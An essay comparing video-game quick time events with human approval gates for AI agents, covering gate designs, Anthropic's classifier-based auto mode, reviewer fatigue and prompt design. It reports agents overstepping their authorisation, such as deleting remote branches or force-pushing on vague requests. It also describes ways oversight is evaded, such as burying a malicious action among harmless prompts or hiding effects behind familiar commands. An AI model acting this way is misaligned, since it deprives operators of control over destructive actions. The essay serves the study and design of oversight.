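# Quick time events as a model for human approval gates in AI agents

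## How quick time events and approval gates work

A quick time event (QTE) is a scripted moment in a video game when the normal controls stop working and the player must give a prompted input within a short time. Responding in time usually saves the hero from injury or death. QTEs often occur in cutscenes, the scripted, film-like sequences that carry a game's story. A cutscene is interactive when the player must respond at certain points.

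An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking a series of actions, such as running commands or sending messages. An approval gate is a point where the agent must stop until a person, called the operator, allows its next action.

Quick time events (QTEs) and approval gates have a similar structure. In both, a sequence that could have run by itself stops or changes at a chosen point, a prompt appears, and one button press determines how the sequence continues. Their purposes differ, though. Game designers use QTEs mostly to hold a player's attention and make a scene exciting, while software companies build approval gates so that someone checks an action before it happens. A feature that keeps a player alert may not help an operator judge a command, so the two have to be compared part by part.

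### A quick time event, step by step

*Full Reactive Eyes Entertainment* (Rogers, 2011), a design analysis from Game Developer magazine, describes a simple case from the adventure game Uncharted (2007). The hero, Nathan Drake, falls from a ledge and lands on his back. The game suspends normal control, so the usual buttons no longer make Drake run or jump. The camera swings up to show a large piece of rock breaking off the cliff face and sliding toward the ground. Then a picture of a controller button appears on the screen for an instant.

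The program now checks only whether the player presses that button in time. If so, Drake rolls out of the way and the rock crashes down where he had been lying. If not, a brief cutscene shows his death. The studio prepared both scenes in advance.

In a QTE, a button that normally makes the character jump might instead throw a punch, dodge a bullet or cut a missile in half with a sword. Rogers calls such prompts "micro-tutorials", because the player learns the necessary move from the icon a moment before the character has to make it. The player doesn't have to work out that Drake should roll, or which way.

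A QTE lets a simple input stand for a complicated act, which designers see as an advantage. When a rival director mocked the prompts in Heavenly Sword (2007), Kyle Shubel of Sony's American games division replied that they let players do things that ordinary controls could hardly allow, such as running down ropes and leaping from one to the next as enemies cut them. He said that doing this manually would frustrate 99 percent of players.

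A quick time event (QTE) can also keep people watching. Resident Evil 4 has a long knife fight in which the hero and the villain argue, revealing much of the plot. Button prompts interrupt the scene throughout, and the player can't skip it. Rogers says this kind of QTE "enhances" a cutscene by giving the player a reason to stay involved in the story. Metal Gear Solid 4 has a milder version, with optional prompts that last a fraction of a second and reward an attentive player with another camera angle or a piece of concept art. The consequences of missing a prompt range from a slightly longer chase to losing the whole game, depending on the title.

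### From Dragon's Lair to Shenmue

Histories of quick time events usually start with Dragon's Lair, a 1983 arcade game. Its cabinet held a laser disc player and a simple computer. The disc contained 22 minutes of hand-drawn animation by Don Bluth, formerly of Disney, and the computer selected which clip to play next. Most games at the time showed small, blocky figures, but Dragon's Lair looked like a cartoon that the player could control.

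Players could not really steer *Dragon's Lair*. *The Laser Craze*, an article on the games-history blog The Digital Antiquarian, explains why. Rick Dyer, who conceived the game, had wanted to make an interactive storybook with menus for choosing what to do next. Arcade owners needed a game that ended within a few minutes so that players would insert another coin, so action sequences replaced the menus. For a while the team kept some choices, such as a room with several doors that each led to a different scene, but eventually they dropped those too. They settled on what they called a "threat/resolve" model, in which a threat appears and the player either makes the required movement within a set time or watches a death scene. One of the longest of the thirty or so scenes lasts almost a minute and requires thirteen movements.

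Seb Chan, of the Australian screen museum ACMI, describes how the game plays in explaining why the museum exhibits the machine. The player has a split second to react to a subtle flash in the picture, every threat has exactly one correct movement, and there are no alternative routes. The difficulty setting changes only how precise the player's timing must be. People learned the game by trial and error, or by standing behind other players and noting their moves. Once they knew the moves, the game was trivial because the correct moves never changed.

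The team arrived at the QTE by removing the decisions from a game and keeping the reactions. Dyer's storybook was more like an approval gate than the arcade game was, because a person considered a situation and chose what should happen.

Dragon's Lair gave few clear signs of what to press or when. Some later laser disc games put the instruction on the screen, so the player no longer had to guess from the animation what the hero should do. Super Don Quix-ote (1984) laid an icon over the animation to show the moment and direction of each correct input, and Time Gal and Road Blaster used similar prompts in 1985.

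The modern form arrived with Shenmue, which Sega released for its Dreamcast console in 1999. Players spend most of the game walking, talking, searching and fighting with ordinary controls. QTEs appear as interludes, often at the height of a dramatic cutscene. Rogers credits the game's director, Yu Suzuki, with the term "quick time event". The original wording was "Quick Timer Event", which puts more emphasis on the timer. Kotaku's *What Do You Know, All This Time And We've Got 'QTE' Wrong* explains that a reader pointed out this wording in Shenmue's manual, and that Kotaku's writer also found it in a GameSpot review from 2000.

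At a developers' conference in 2014, Suzuki said that "the goal was a fusion of gameplay and movie" (Graft, 2014, *Yu Suzuki recounts the making of Shenmue*). He had planned about five hours of film scenes in a game of roughly 45 hours. In Read-Only Memory's *The Making of Shenmue*, he again describes his aim as a game that joined play and film, with "cinematic quick-time events". The QTE was meant to let people take part in scenes they would otherwise only watch, and neither account describes it as a check on the player's judgement.

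### An approval gate, step by step

An incident at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, shows what a gate is for. Software developers often use a program called Git to manage their code, and they divide work in progress into branches. Some branches exist only on a developer's own machine, while remote branches sit on a server where colleagues may be using them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering article from March 2026, describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the remote branches, built a pattern to select some of them, and issued a command to delete those.

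Anthropic gives the case as an example of what a safeguard should block. The request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the local branches. The agent understood the general goal and had no hostile purpose, but it took more initiative than the user had authorised.

Suppose that an approval gate stands between the agent and the deletion. The general mechanism is visible in the documentation of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, for its Agents SDK, a toolkit with which developers build agents. With that mechanism, the request to tidy the repository would go like this:

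1. The agent proposes the deletion. In technical terms it produces a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and the inputs to give it. The branches are still there.
2. The software around the model checks an approval rule. The developer may have marked the tool as one that always needs approval, or may have written a rule that looks at the inputs. In one of OpenAI's examples, a tool that sends email needs approval only if the subject line contains a particular word.
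3. If the rule requires approval and no stored decision covers the case, the software doesn't run the command. It records the request, pauses the agent at the end of the turn, and returns a list of everything that awaits a decision.
4. The operator sees a prompt. At its simplest this is the text of the delete command with a button for each answer.
5. The operator approves or rejects the command. The toolkit also lets a developer offer a standing answer, which approves or rejects every later use of the same tool for the rest of the run.
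6. After an approval, the command runs and the branches disappear. After a refusal, the command never runs, and the model receives a message to that effect. The agent then carries on from the point where it stopped, and might ask the user which branches to remove.

An approval gate stops an overconfident agent just as it stops a cautious one, provided that the rule covers the action. In OpenAI's developer guide, which uses the example of a tool that cancels customer orders, the model can decide that an action is needed, but the run still waits for a person. A rule that covered only local deletions would not stop the agent in the branch example.

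The developer decides how long the pause lasts. Cloudflare, whose platform hosts websites and software, offers a gate that can wait for months without keeping the agent running. That suits an expense claim awaiting a manager's approval better than a programmer's half-finished task, but both cases involve approval gates.

When Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, asks for approval, the user can approve the action once, approve it and choose "don't ask again", or deny it. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* sorts tools into tiers and states for each tier whether the tools need approval and what "don't ask again" does. According to Anthropic's help pages, the prompt includes "don't ask again" only when there is room to show everything that the option would allow. Users can also attach a comment to most decisions, such as "local branches only" on a refusal.

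### The range of gates in use

Most commercial agents have some form of approval gate. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, surveyed 21 agent products, 59 academic papers and 26 security add-ons as of April 2026. They found gates, which they call "runtime approval", in 15 of the products. Four of the six dimensions in their taxonomy describe the basic design of a gate: what the operator approves, how specific each approval is, when the prompt appears, and which answers are available. The other two cover the information in the prompt and the methods for reducing the number of prompts.

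The operator usually approves a single command or call. Claude Code requested approval for every shell command by default at the time of the survey, and ChatGPT's Actions feature requested it for every call to an outside service. IsolateGPT, a research system, bundles related actions into one decision. Devin, a programming agent, has its user approve a plan before it starts and then review the finished code changes. Some prompts in Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex concern a wider permission, such as access outside the agent's normal working area.

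Granularity, the second of the four, is the amount of activity that one answer covers. A gate may require approval for each command, tool, plan or session. In the branch example, an operator approving each command would have seen the deletion itself. An operator approving a plan might have seen only a line such as "remove stale branches", which does not distinguish local branches from remote ones. An operator approving the whole session would have done so before the deletion came up. Some designs adjust the granularity to the estimated risk, so that a harmless command runs without approval and a dangerous one triggers a prompt.

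The trigger is the rule or script that determines when a prompt appears. Wang and colleagues found that some products request approval before every action, while others do so only when an action would leave a sandbox, an environment that limits which files and networks the agent can reach. Other triggers depend on estimated risk, a list of dangerous commands, or user-written rules. Microsoft's Agent Framework also lets an agent request human input when its confidence is low.

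ChatGPT's Actions let the user answer only "allow" or "deny". The most common arrangement also let one approval apply for the whole session or permanently. LangChain, a toolkit for developers, lets the operator approve, reject or edit the action. In the branch example, the operator could narrow the pattern until it matched only the branches the user wanted to delete. Devin and Microsoft's framework accept written feedback with a decision. The administrator settings in Cursor, a code editor, have four levels: allow, warn, require further approval, and deny.

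The survey relies on public documentation, so it may miss undocumented features, and its findings go out of date quickly. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that a classifier, a model that judges each proposed action, now replaces most individual approval prompts in new sessions on most of the company's subscription plans. The product returns to manual approval if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session and the agent can't make progress. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. In Claude Code at least, human approval has become an exception that happens when somebody chooses it or after repeated blocks.

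### The parts side by side

The falling rock and the remote branches have the same parts, including a default, which is what happens if nobody responds.

| Part | QTE: the falling rock | Approval gate: the remote branches |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The script reaches a fixed point, Drake's fall | The agent proposes a deletion, and a rule requires approval |
| What stops | The player's normal controls | The agent |
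| Prompt | A view of the rock, then a picture of one button | The command, or in some products a plan or a list of changes |
| Response | Press that button | Approve or reject; in some products edit, comment or "don't ask again" |
| Time limit | An instant | The developer's choice, up to months |
| Default | Drake dies | The branches stay and the agent waits |
| Consequence | One of two prepared scenes | A real deletion, or a refusal that goes back to the agent |
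| Repetition | A replay brings the same prompt with the same right answer | Later prompts look similar but concern other actions |

A QTE takes control away from the player while the rock keeps falling. An approval gate takes control away from the agent instead, so the operator can in principle leave the prompt on the screen, look up who owns the branches, and come back. The player in Uncharted must also act to prevent the harm, whereas the branches are safe until the operator acts.

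The main difference, which underlies all of these rows, is that a game's designer knows the correct input beforehand, while an approval gate exists because nobody has yet established whether the action is right. The game can therefore mark a player's response as a success or a failure the moment it arrives. The gate's software accepts either "approve" or "reject" and has no correct answer to check the response against.

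Some action games let players turn off QTEs, often to accommodate people who can't press buttons quickly. The game can then play the successful scene, so the player misses none of the story. But when an operator turns off an approval gate, the agent goes ahead with whatever it proposed, whether or not it was right.

Some QTEs offer a real choice, with no single correct response. In Mass Effect 2, a prompt may appear briefly during a conversation, and the player can step in, for good or ill, or let the moment pass. The game's writers still scripted what follows from each choice. Approval gates differ because nobody has determined in advance what will follow from an action such as deleting a colleague's branch.

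Because the software cannot check whether the operator's answer is right, a gate is only as reliable as the operator's attention and judgement, which can fail in several ways. Habituation is the decline in attention to a stimulus that is repeated without consequence. An operator who has seen the same grey box forty times may no longer notice that the forty-first contains the word "remote". Approval fatigue is the tendency of operators who see many prompts to approve them without examining them. Anthropic cites it as a reason for building auto mode, and reported in March 2026 that users accepted 93% of prompts. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can affect an operator even at the first prompt if the agent seems competent.

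## Choosing which moments require a response

A game's script fixes the moment of each QTE, but a developer who adds an approval gate to an agent has no script. Nobody knew beforehand that the agent would try to delete remote branches, so nobody could place a prompt just before that action. The developer has to write the trigger as a general rule, which the software applies to actions no one has seen yet.

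Phone makers faced a milder version of this problem, and Wu, Yang and colleagues explain in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* why the phone makers' solutions don't transfer to agents. An app can request permissions at installation because its developers know which resources it will use. An agent booking a flight may learn only halfway through that a travel tool needs the user's passport number. Phones later moved to asking at the moment of use, which works when an app needs only a few sensitive resources. An agent may need several for a single request, so it would interrupt the user repeatedly.

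A rule based only on the action can also make mistakes. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026), a test of automated guards for agents, is based on the premise that the same action can be acceptable or forbidden depending on authorization. For example, deleting a remote branch is acceptable if the user asked for exactly that.

### Kinds of trigger

The simplest rule is to ask about everything. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the agent stops before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. The developer doesn't have to predict which actions need approval, but many users make exceptions. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had created a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off. Many of the rules allow any command that runs Python,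 which comes close to allowing everything, because a Python script can delete files or send data elsewhere.

Allow and deny lists make the exceptions deliberate. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes the usual order: deny rules first block some actions unconditionally, allow rules then let low-risk actions run, and a person decides the rest. Lists are fast and predictable, but they match a command's wording rather than its effect. In an example from Anthropic's configuration guide, a rule that prompts for every command beginning with "git push" doesn't fire if the agent puts an extra option between the two words. Even a narrow allow rule can let through a destructive option that its author never considered.

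A user who chooses "don't ask again" is in effect adding to the allow list. Amazon Web Services (AWS) points out in *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* that people exercise judgement on a standing approval when they grant it, not when the agent acts. AWS recommends limiting each standing approval to a specific command, form of input or resource, rather than approving every future operation of a given type.

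Huang and Zhou sort actions into risk tiers by whether someone can undo them and how much damage they would do if they were wrong. AWS suggests a baseline in which reading needs no approval, low-risk changes need one reviewer, and payments, data deletion and outside communications need stricter approval, perhaps from several people. Having too few tiers delays safe actions, while having too many makes the classification complicated to maintain. The software also has to identify correctly what a command will affect. Anthropic lists honest mistakes among the causes of dangerous actions, such as an agent mistaking a shared resource for a test copy. A tier system that relied on the same wrong label would put the action in the wrong tier.

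An operator can also approve a whole plan. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent normally reads, researches and writes a proposal, and can't edit the source code until the user accepts it. The user sees one prompt, while it is still easy to change course. According to Anthropic, users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. That suggests people engage more with plans, although someone may reject a plan because they want a different feature, not because they spotted a danger. The agent runs the commands that carry out the plan after the user approves it, and if the user chooses "Yes, and use auto mode", a model checks those commands.

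A screening model can compare a proposed action with what the user asked for, which a list can't do. Wu and colleagues tested a related idea for data sharing, using permission decisions from 205 people to build a model that predicted what each person would allow. It was right 85.1% of the time, or 66.9% without a record of that person's earlier choices. AWS objects to letting a language model make the final decision, because hostile text in a request could cause the model to rate the request as low-risk. It wants fixed rules to decide, with a model's assessment as an optional input. But a fixed rule can't determine whether "clean up old branches" was meant to include the remote ones.

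### Auto mode in Claude Code

Anthropic's auto mode combines lists, tiers and a screening model. In the design that Anthropic published in March 2026, each action falls into one of three tiers:

1. Tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading files or searching text, run immediately. So do actions that match the user's own allow rules, except that auto mode sets aside rules broad enough to permit arbitrary code.
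2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run immediately, because the user can review them later through version control.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

The classifier works in two stages. The first answers yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the second reasons step by step about the same information before deciding. Both stages see the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. It also removes tool output, where hostile instructions are most likely to appear, which partly addresses AWS's objection.

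Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, and on 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Benign actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial data leaks missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage cuts the number of wrong blocks from about 850 to about 40 per 10,000 benign actions, but it also releases some dangerous actions that the first stage had caught. The 17% figure is based on only about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 9% and 30%.

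In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed set of code changes, and the agent might force-push, which overwrites the history on the server. The force-push is related to the request, but the user never agreed to overwrite the history.

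Anthropic has since changed the system. According to its November 2026 documentation, interactive terminal and VS Code sessions now start in auto mode on every plan. The classifier usually runs on Claude Sonnet 5, whereas the March figures came from a version that used Sonnet 4.6. Before a command that could discard unsaved work runs, the software now checks whether there is any and shows the classifier the result.

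The classifier's hard denials, which cover sending private data outside the organisation, block an action whatever the user says. Its softer denials cover destructive actions, and either a listed exception or the user's explicit intent can override them. A general request doesn't count as explicit intent. In Anthropic's example, "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a force-push, but "force-push this branch" does. Users who want to decide certain actions themselves can write an "ask" rule, which brings up a prompt even in auto mode.

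Such rules help only if somebody has stated what the agent may touch. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou et al., 2026) tested the automatic checkers in three products on tasks such as cancelling jobs and cleaning up branches. The checkers approved 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in OpenAI's Codex. These rates are much higher than Anthropic's 17%, but the benchmark deliberately leaves the limits of each request unclear. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose, and the answer key permits deleting only the user's own.

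Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in the output of any earlier command. Stronger checking models brought no consistent improvement, but when one sentence stating the limits was added, the checkers missed only 8% to 26% of the same actions and blocked fewer legitimate ones. When the agents received that sentence at the start, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. The researchers took the sentences from the answer key, so users who had to think of the limits themselves would probably benefit less. Even so, asking at the start whose files to delete might have made a later approval prompt unnecessary.

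### When a prompt is worth its cost

All of these triggers involve a judgement about which interruptions are worth making, and a short calculation can make that judgement explicit. A prompt prevents a loss only if the action is bad and the operator catches it. The prompt also takes up the operator's time, and the operator may refuse an action that was perfectly good. A prompt is therefore worth its cost when

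p × c × L > k + (1 − p) × f × W

- p is the chance that the action is bad.
- c is the chance that the operator catches a bad action.
- L is the loss that a refusal would avoid.
- k is the cost of the interruption.
- f is the chance that the operator refuses a good action.
- W is the cost of such a wrong refusal.

Consider an agent that wants to delete some branches. There is a 1% chance that the deletion is a mistake, which would take 1,000 minutes, or about two working days, to repair. The operator takes half a minute to read the prompt and wrongly refuses 2% of good actions, wasting ten minutes each time. Asking for approval therefore uses about 0.7 minutes on average, including the time lost to wrong refusals.

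An experiment that Anthropic reported in August 2026 provides an estimate of the catch rate. Each of 1,053 paid testers saw one clearly dangerous command in place of an ordinary prompt. They refused about 17% of these commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. At 17%, the prompt saves an expected 0.01 × 0.17 × 1,000 = 1.7 minutes, which is enough to justify the interruption. At 5%, it saves only 0.5 minutes, which is not enough, even though the deletion is just as risky. The chance of a mistake has to exceed about 0.4% to justify prompting a fresh operator, and about 1.4% to justify prompting a tired one.

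The calculation so far treats each prompt separately, but an extra prompt can make the operator less likely to catch a bad action at the next one. Suppose that in a session of 100 actions, ten are risky, each with a 5% chance of being bad, and the other 90 are routine, each with a 0.1% chance. The losses and costs are the same as before.

If the agent asks only about the ten risky actions, the operator's catch rate stays at 17%. The prompts save an expected 85 minutes and take about 7 minutes to answer. Suppose instead that the agent asks about all 100 actions, and the catch rate is 17% for the first 50 prompts and 5% for the rest. If the risky actions are spread evenly, the average catch rate for them is 11%. The prompts then save only about 65 minutes and take about 70 to answer. Asking ten times as often prevents less damage because the operator has less attention left for the risky actions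 after answering routine prompts. Real attention wouldn't drop all at once at the fiftieth prompt, but any large enough decline has the same effect.

A very large loss can justify a prompt even when the operator is tired. If a mistaken deletion would lose 100,000 minutes and has a 1% chance of happening, the expected loss is 1,000 minutes. An operator who catches 5% of mistakes reduces that by only 50 minutes, so the prompt is worth having but is a poor safeguard. A rule that forbids the action, or a backup that makes it reversible, would reduce the loss far more.

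Screening commands with a classifier also reduces the value of prompting the operator, who then adds protection only by catching what the classifier misses. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers refused six of the 116 that it let through. Adding their refusals would have raised the total to 943. However, the testers were working through routine prompts in a test environment, and someone who saw only occasional doubtful cases might do better.

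Wrong refusals can outweigh the mistakes that an extra check prevents. In one comparison in *Same Operation, Different Permission*, adding a second automated reviewer removed one incorrect approval but vetoed 171 lawful requests. If each wrong refusal took ten minutes, avoiding that one mistake would take 1,710 minutes.

### How much oversight one person can give

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates what happens when prompts wear out a reviewer. Turan labelled 125 actions by coding agents as safe, needing approval or needing to be blocked, and deliberately included many hard cases. Fixed rules gave the clear cases a risk score and a language model scored the rest. A guard sends an action to the reviewer if its score reaches a chosen threshold, and lets it run otherwise.

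Mistakes have unequal costs in this model. Asking about a safe action costs 1. Letting an action run without the approval it needed costs 5, and letting one run from the "blocked" group costs 50. With a reviewer who never tires, these costs favour asking about almost everything. Turan then gives the reviewer a capacity, C, and sets the reviewer's reliability after ℓ reviews to

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

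With a capacity of 25, for example, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews. Reliability then falls by two percentage points with each further review until it reaches 20% at the 65th, where it stays. The simulation tests different thresholds and counts the dangerous actions that get through, whether the guard or the reviewer missed them.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to send for review | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through when the reviewer sees everything |
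|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan simulated reviewers rather than testing people, and acknowledges that the result follows directly from the assumed fatigue. The percentages shouldn't guide anyone's settings. By Turan's labels, 83 of the 125 actions needed approval or blocking, so a good guard would send many of them to a person. In ordinary work, where most commands are harmless, the same reasoning leads to far fewer prompts. The simulated reviewer also makes no mistakes at first, whereas Anthropic's testers missed more than four-fifths of dangerous commands even early in a session.

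The labels are open to dispute. Turan had a language model label the same actions in the roles of three reviewers with different attitudes to risk. The "pragmatic" reviewer called 87 of the 125 actions safe, and the "cautious" one only 45. A developer who sets a threshold is partly choosing between such attitudes.

An attacker could also exploit a guard that requests approval too often by hiding one malicious action behind a stream of harmless ones. When the simulated guard requested approval for 88% of routine actions, the attack succeeded 40% of the time with 50 harmless actions. When it requested approval for 26%, the attack never succeeded with fewer than roughly 100.

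### When to check a long task

Turan's guard checks actions one at a time. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) studied how often a person should check on an agent during a long task. They first watched eight people supervise agents on tasks such as planning trips, filling shopping carts and editing images. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end. When the result was wrong, they usually went back through the steps from the beginning, found the first mistake, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while it redid the rest.

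The researchers turned this pattern into a model that schedules checks to minimise the user's expected time. For each possible interval between checks, the model counts the time to confirm the latest result. If the result is wrong, it adds the time to search the steps since the last check, correct the first error and redo the work from there. It weights these times by the chance of an error at each step, then works backwards from the end of the task to find the best schedule.

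In one example, the agent's five steps have success rates of 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85%, and confirming, inspecting or redoing a step takes one unit of time. Once the user has verified the first step, the best schedule puts checks after the second, third and fifth. The later steps are more reliable, so the user can wait until the fourth and fifth are both done before checking again.

Zhou and colleagues then tested the schedule on 48 people, using a simulated agent whose errors were based on real failures. The schedule cut the average time per task by 13.54% compared with a single check at the end, from about 265 to 229 seconds, and 39 of the 48 participants preferred it. The benefit depended on when the agent went wrong. The schedule saved about 29% of the time after an early error and about 2% after one in the middle, but the extra checks made the task 4.5% slower after a late error.

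The simulated agent had only about a one-in-three chance of finishing a task without an error, and the model would schedule fewer checks for a more accurate agent. These checks differ from approval gates because the user confirms work that the agent has already done. Checking afterward is reasonable for a shopping cart, where the agent can redo a wrong step, but it would be too late for a deleted branch or an email to the wrong person. The only loss the model includes is time, and Zhou and colleagues leave to future work mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, which would apply however accurate the agent seemed.

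## What the prompt shows

A QTE prompt shows the player which button to press, but an approval prompt can only show evidence for the reviewer to judge, and the choice of evidence affects how many bad actions get through.

### The icon as a very short lesson

Rogers came up with the idea of the "micro-tutorial" by asking why the icon is needed. In God Hand (2006), the hero can sometimes put an enemy in a headlock, and a button icon appears on the screen when the move is available. The enemies generally don't show that they are open to the move, so without the icon the player wouldn't know when to press the button.

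Berserk: The Thousand-year Oath (2003) has a similar move but no icon. When an ogre swings its club, the action freezes for an instant just before the blow lands. That freeze is the cue to press the usual block button, so the player reads the scene and applies a skill learned earlier.

A QTE icon shows the player which button to press, so the player doesn't have to read the situation or already know the move. Knudsen (2014), in *An attempt to dissect quick time events*, gives the usual reason for the prompt, which is that the character is about to do something outside the normal set of moves and the player has had no chance to learn the input. Unlike an ordinary tutorial, a QTE often doesn't prepare the player to act without prompts later, because the next prompt may give the same button another meaning.

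Tomonobu Itagaki, the director who mocked Heavenly Sword, said he had never played a good game that put a big icon of the required button on the screen. Knudsen complains that the player has nothing to plan or evaluate and just accepts the prompt as the solution, which is about as interesting as switching on the light at home.

Both men were complaining about dull games, but the habit of obeying the icon would be dangerous at an approval gate. The icon always shows the player the right input, while an operator who treats a prompt as an instruction to approve will also approve the agent's mistakes.

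### Watching for the icon

The icon also competes with the scene for attention. In Resident Evil 4, a boulder rolls down a path after the hero, Leon Kennedy. Knudsen describes staring at the part of the screen where the prompt would appear, instead of at Leon or the boulder, and watching Leon again only after pressing the button. This is one player's account, not a measurement, but a short time limit could easily have that effect, because looking at the boulder doesn't help the player and might delay the button press.

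A player who watches only for the button prompt misses a few seconds of animation. At an approval gate, an operator who looks only for the "approve" button misses the user's request, the agent's work so far and the state of the files, and the right answer depends on all of these.

People who oversee agents can miss the wider scene even when they try to watch it. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied people supervising Operator, an OpenAI agent that operates a web browser by viewing the screen and clicking. The researchers built 16 tasks around dark patterns, which are interface designs that manipulate users, such as a consent setting that is on unless the user turns it off. Each of 22 people did eight tasks alone and supervised Operator on the other eight. They supervised by watching a recording of the agent beside a panel showing its written plan. Letting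 the recording run counted as approval, and skipping counted as an objection.

People generally avoided the tricks more often when supervising the agent than when working alone. The share who avoided the trick rose on ten tasks, stayed at 100% on four and fell on two. For settings that were on by default, it rose from 33% to 80%. Operator had resisted dark patterns better than the other agents in an earlier test, so the agent itself may explain some of the improvement.

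Yet people seem to have noticed less when they supervised the agent. They reported seeing no dark pattern in 66% of cases, compared with 59% when they worked alone. That gap is small enough to be chance, but the interviews are stronger evidence. Several people had looked only at the product the agent chose, or only at the one browser tab it opened. One said of the alternatives, "I did not even see other ones."

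The supervisors often avoided a trick they hadn't recognised because they stopped the task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions. That works only if the agent does something visibly odd, so they would have no reason to stop an agent that made a plausible choice but missed a better option.

When the agent asked for confirmation, for example before placing an order, people almost always examined the action. A prompt can therefore draw attention, but perhaps only to the step it shows.

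### Leaving out the options

A prompt that lists the possible answers may also let people respond without thinking about the situation. An experiment at Augsburg University offers some evidence, though it tested story choices rather than QTEs. Kistler, Sollfrank and colleagues (2011), in *Full Body Gestures Enhancing a Game Book for Interactive Story Telling*, adapted an adventure book about a shipwreck. A virtual narrator told the story to two players at a time and paused at each decision, such as whether to flee from a hut or stay in it.

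In one version, the options appeared on the screen and players spoke their choice. The other version showed no options, so players had to work out from the story what they could do. They could ask for suggestions if they got stuck. A researcher secretly interpreted what they said, so that errors in speech recognition wouldn't affect the results. All 26 participants tried both versions, and the researchers varied the order.

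The players found the version without options harder to use, rating its ease of use at 1.2 on a scale from −4 to 4, compared with 2.9 for the version with options. But without options they talked with each other for an average of 34.0 seconds instead of 12.2, and looked at each other for 31.5 seconds instead of 9.8. The runs also lasted longer, at 5 minutes 21 seconds compared with 3 minutes 40 seconds. That doesn't account for all the extra talk, because talk also rose from about 6% of the running time to about 11%. Ratings of satisfaction, curiosity and influence over the story did not differ significantly.

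Players could pick from the options when they were displayed, but otherwise had to think about the situation and propose something. This suggests that displaying the options removes some of the work of interpreting a scene. That is convenient in a game, but an approval gate depends on its operator doing that work.

The experiment can't show that hiding options improves safety decisions, because the researchers measured how long people talked rather than how well they chose. Some of the talk may have come from confusion about what the system would accept. An operator usually works alone and already knows that the options are to approve or reject. The hard part is working out what the action would do, and thinking longer can't make up for missing information about it.

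### Commands and their effects

Coding agents usually ask for approval by showing the operator a command. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) examines how software practitioners read these requests, using 18 interviews and a survey in which 107 people answered the questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully and 33.6% said they skim. Some look for one detail in particular, with 31.8% checking the file name and 25.2% focusing on the command or title. These figures are self-reported, so the true share of careful readers may be lower.

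Of those asked, 76.6% said they look more closely when an agent wants to write, delete or gain extra privileges. That helps only if the prompt shows that the action would do one of those things, but prompts often don't show this.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao et al., 2026) analysed 290 public reports about agents misusing their access to files. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, such as deleted documents or leaked passwords, and the rest described demonstrated attacks or software weaknesses. The user's review, or lack of it, contributed to 105 cases. In 80 cases the agent's actions went ahead with automatic approval, in 31 the prompt did not reveal what the command would do, and some cases involved both. People post such reports when something has gone wrong, so the figures don't show how often prompts mislead operators.

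A command can look much larger or much smaller than its effect. In one example, a user asked Codex to replace the word "hello" with "replaced" in a file. The prompt displayed a script that checked whether the file existed, changed that one word and then searched the file for both words. The user could also choose to stop receiving prompts about the editing command.

The opposite case is more dangerous. The command "cargo build" compiles a program written in the language Rust, but it also runs scripts from any outside packages the program uses. If one of those packages is malicious, its script can read the private key that lets the user log in to other computers and change the user's command-line settings. The operator sees only two familiar words, so reading the prompt more carefully wouldn't reveal the danger.

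Zhong and colleagues propose showing users a command's effects instead of the command itself. They built YoloFS, a layer between the agent and the computer's files that holds every change until the user accepts it. The agent can run "cargo build" without a prompt. If a script then tries to read the private key, the user gets a prompt about that file, because nobody can undo a leak. At the end of the session, the user sees which files the agent added, changed, deleted or renamed, and can keep or discard the changes.

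The researchers tested YoloFS on 11 tasks with hidden side effects. The agents could also inspect the effects of each command, and in eight tasks they noticed and reversed the damage. In the other three, the changes stayed on hold, so the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, the agents succeeded 99% of the time, the same rate as without YoloFS, and the user had to respond less often.

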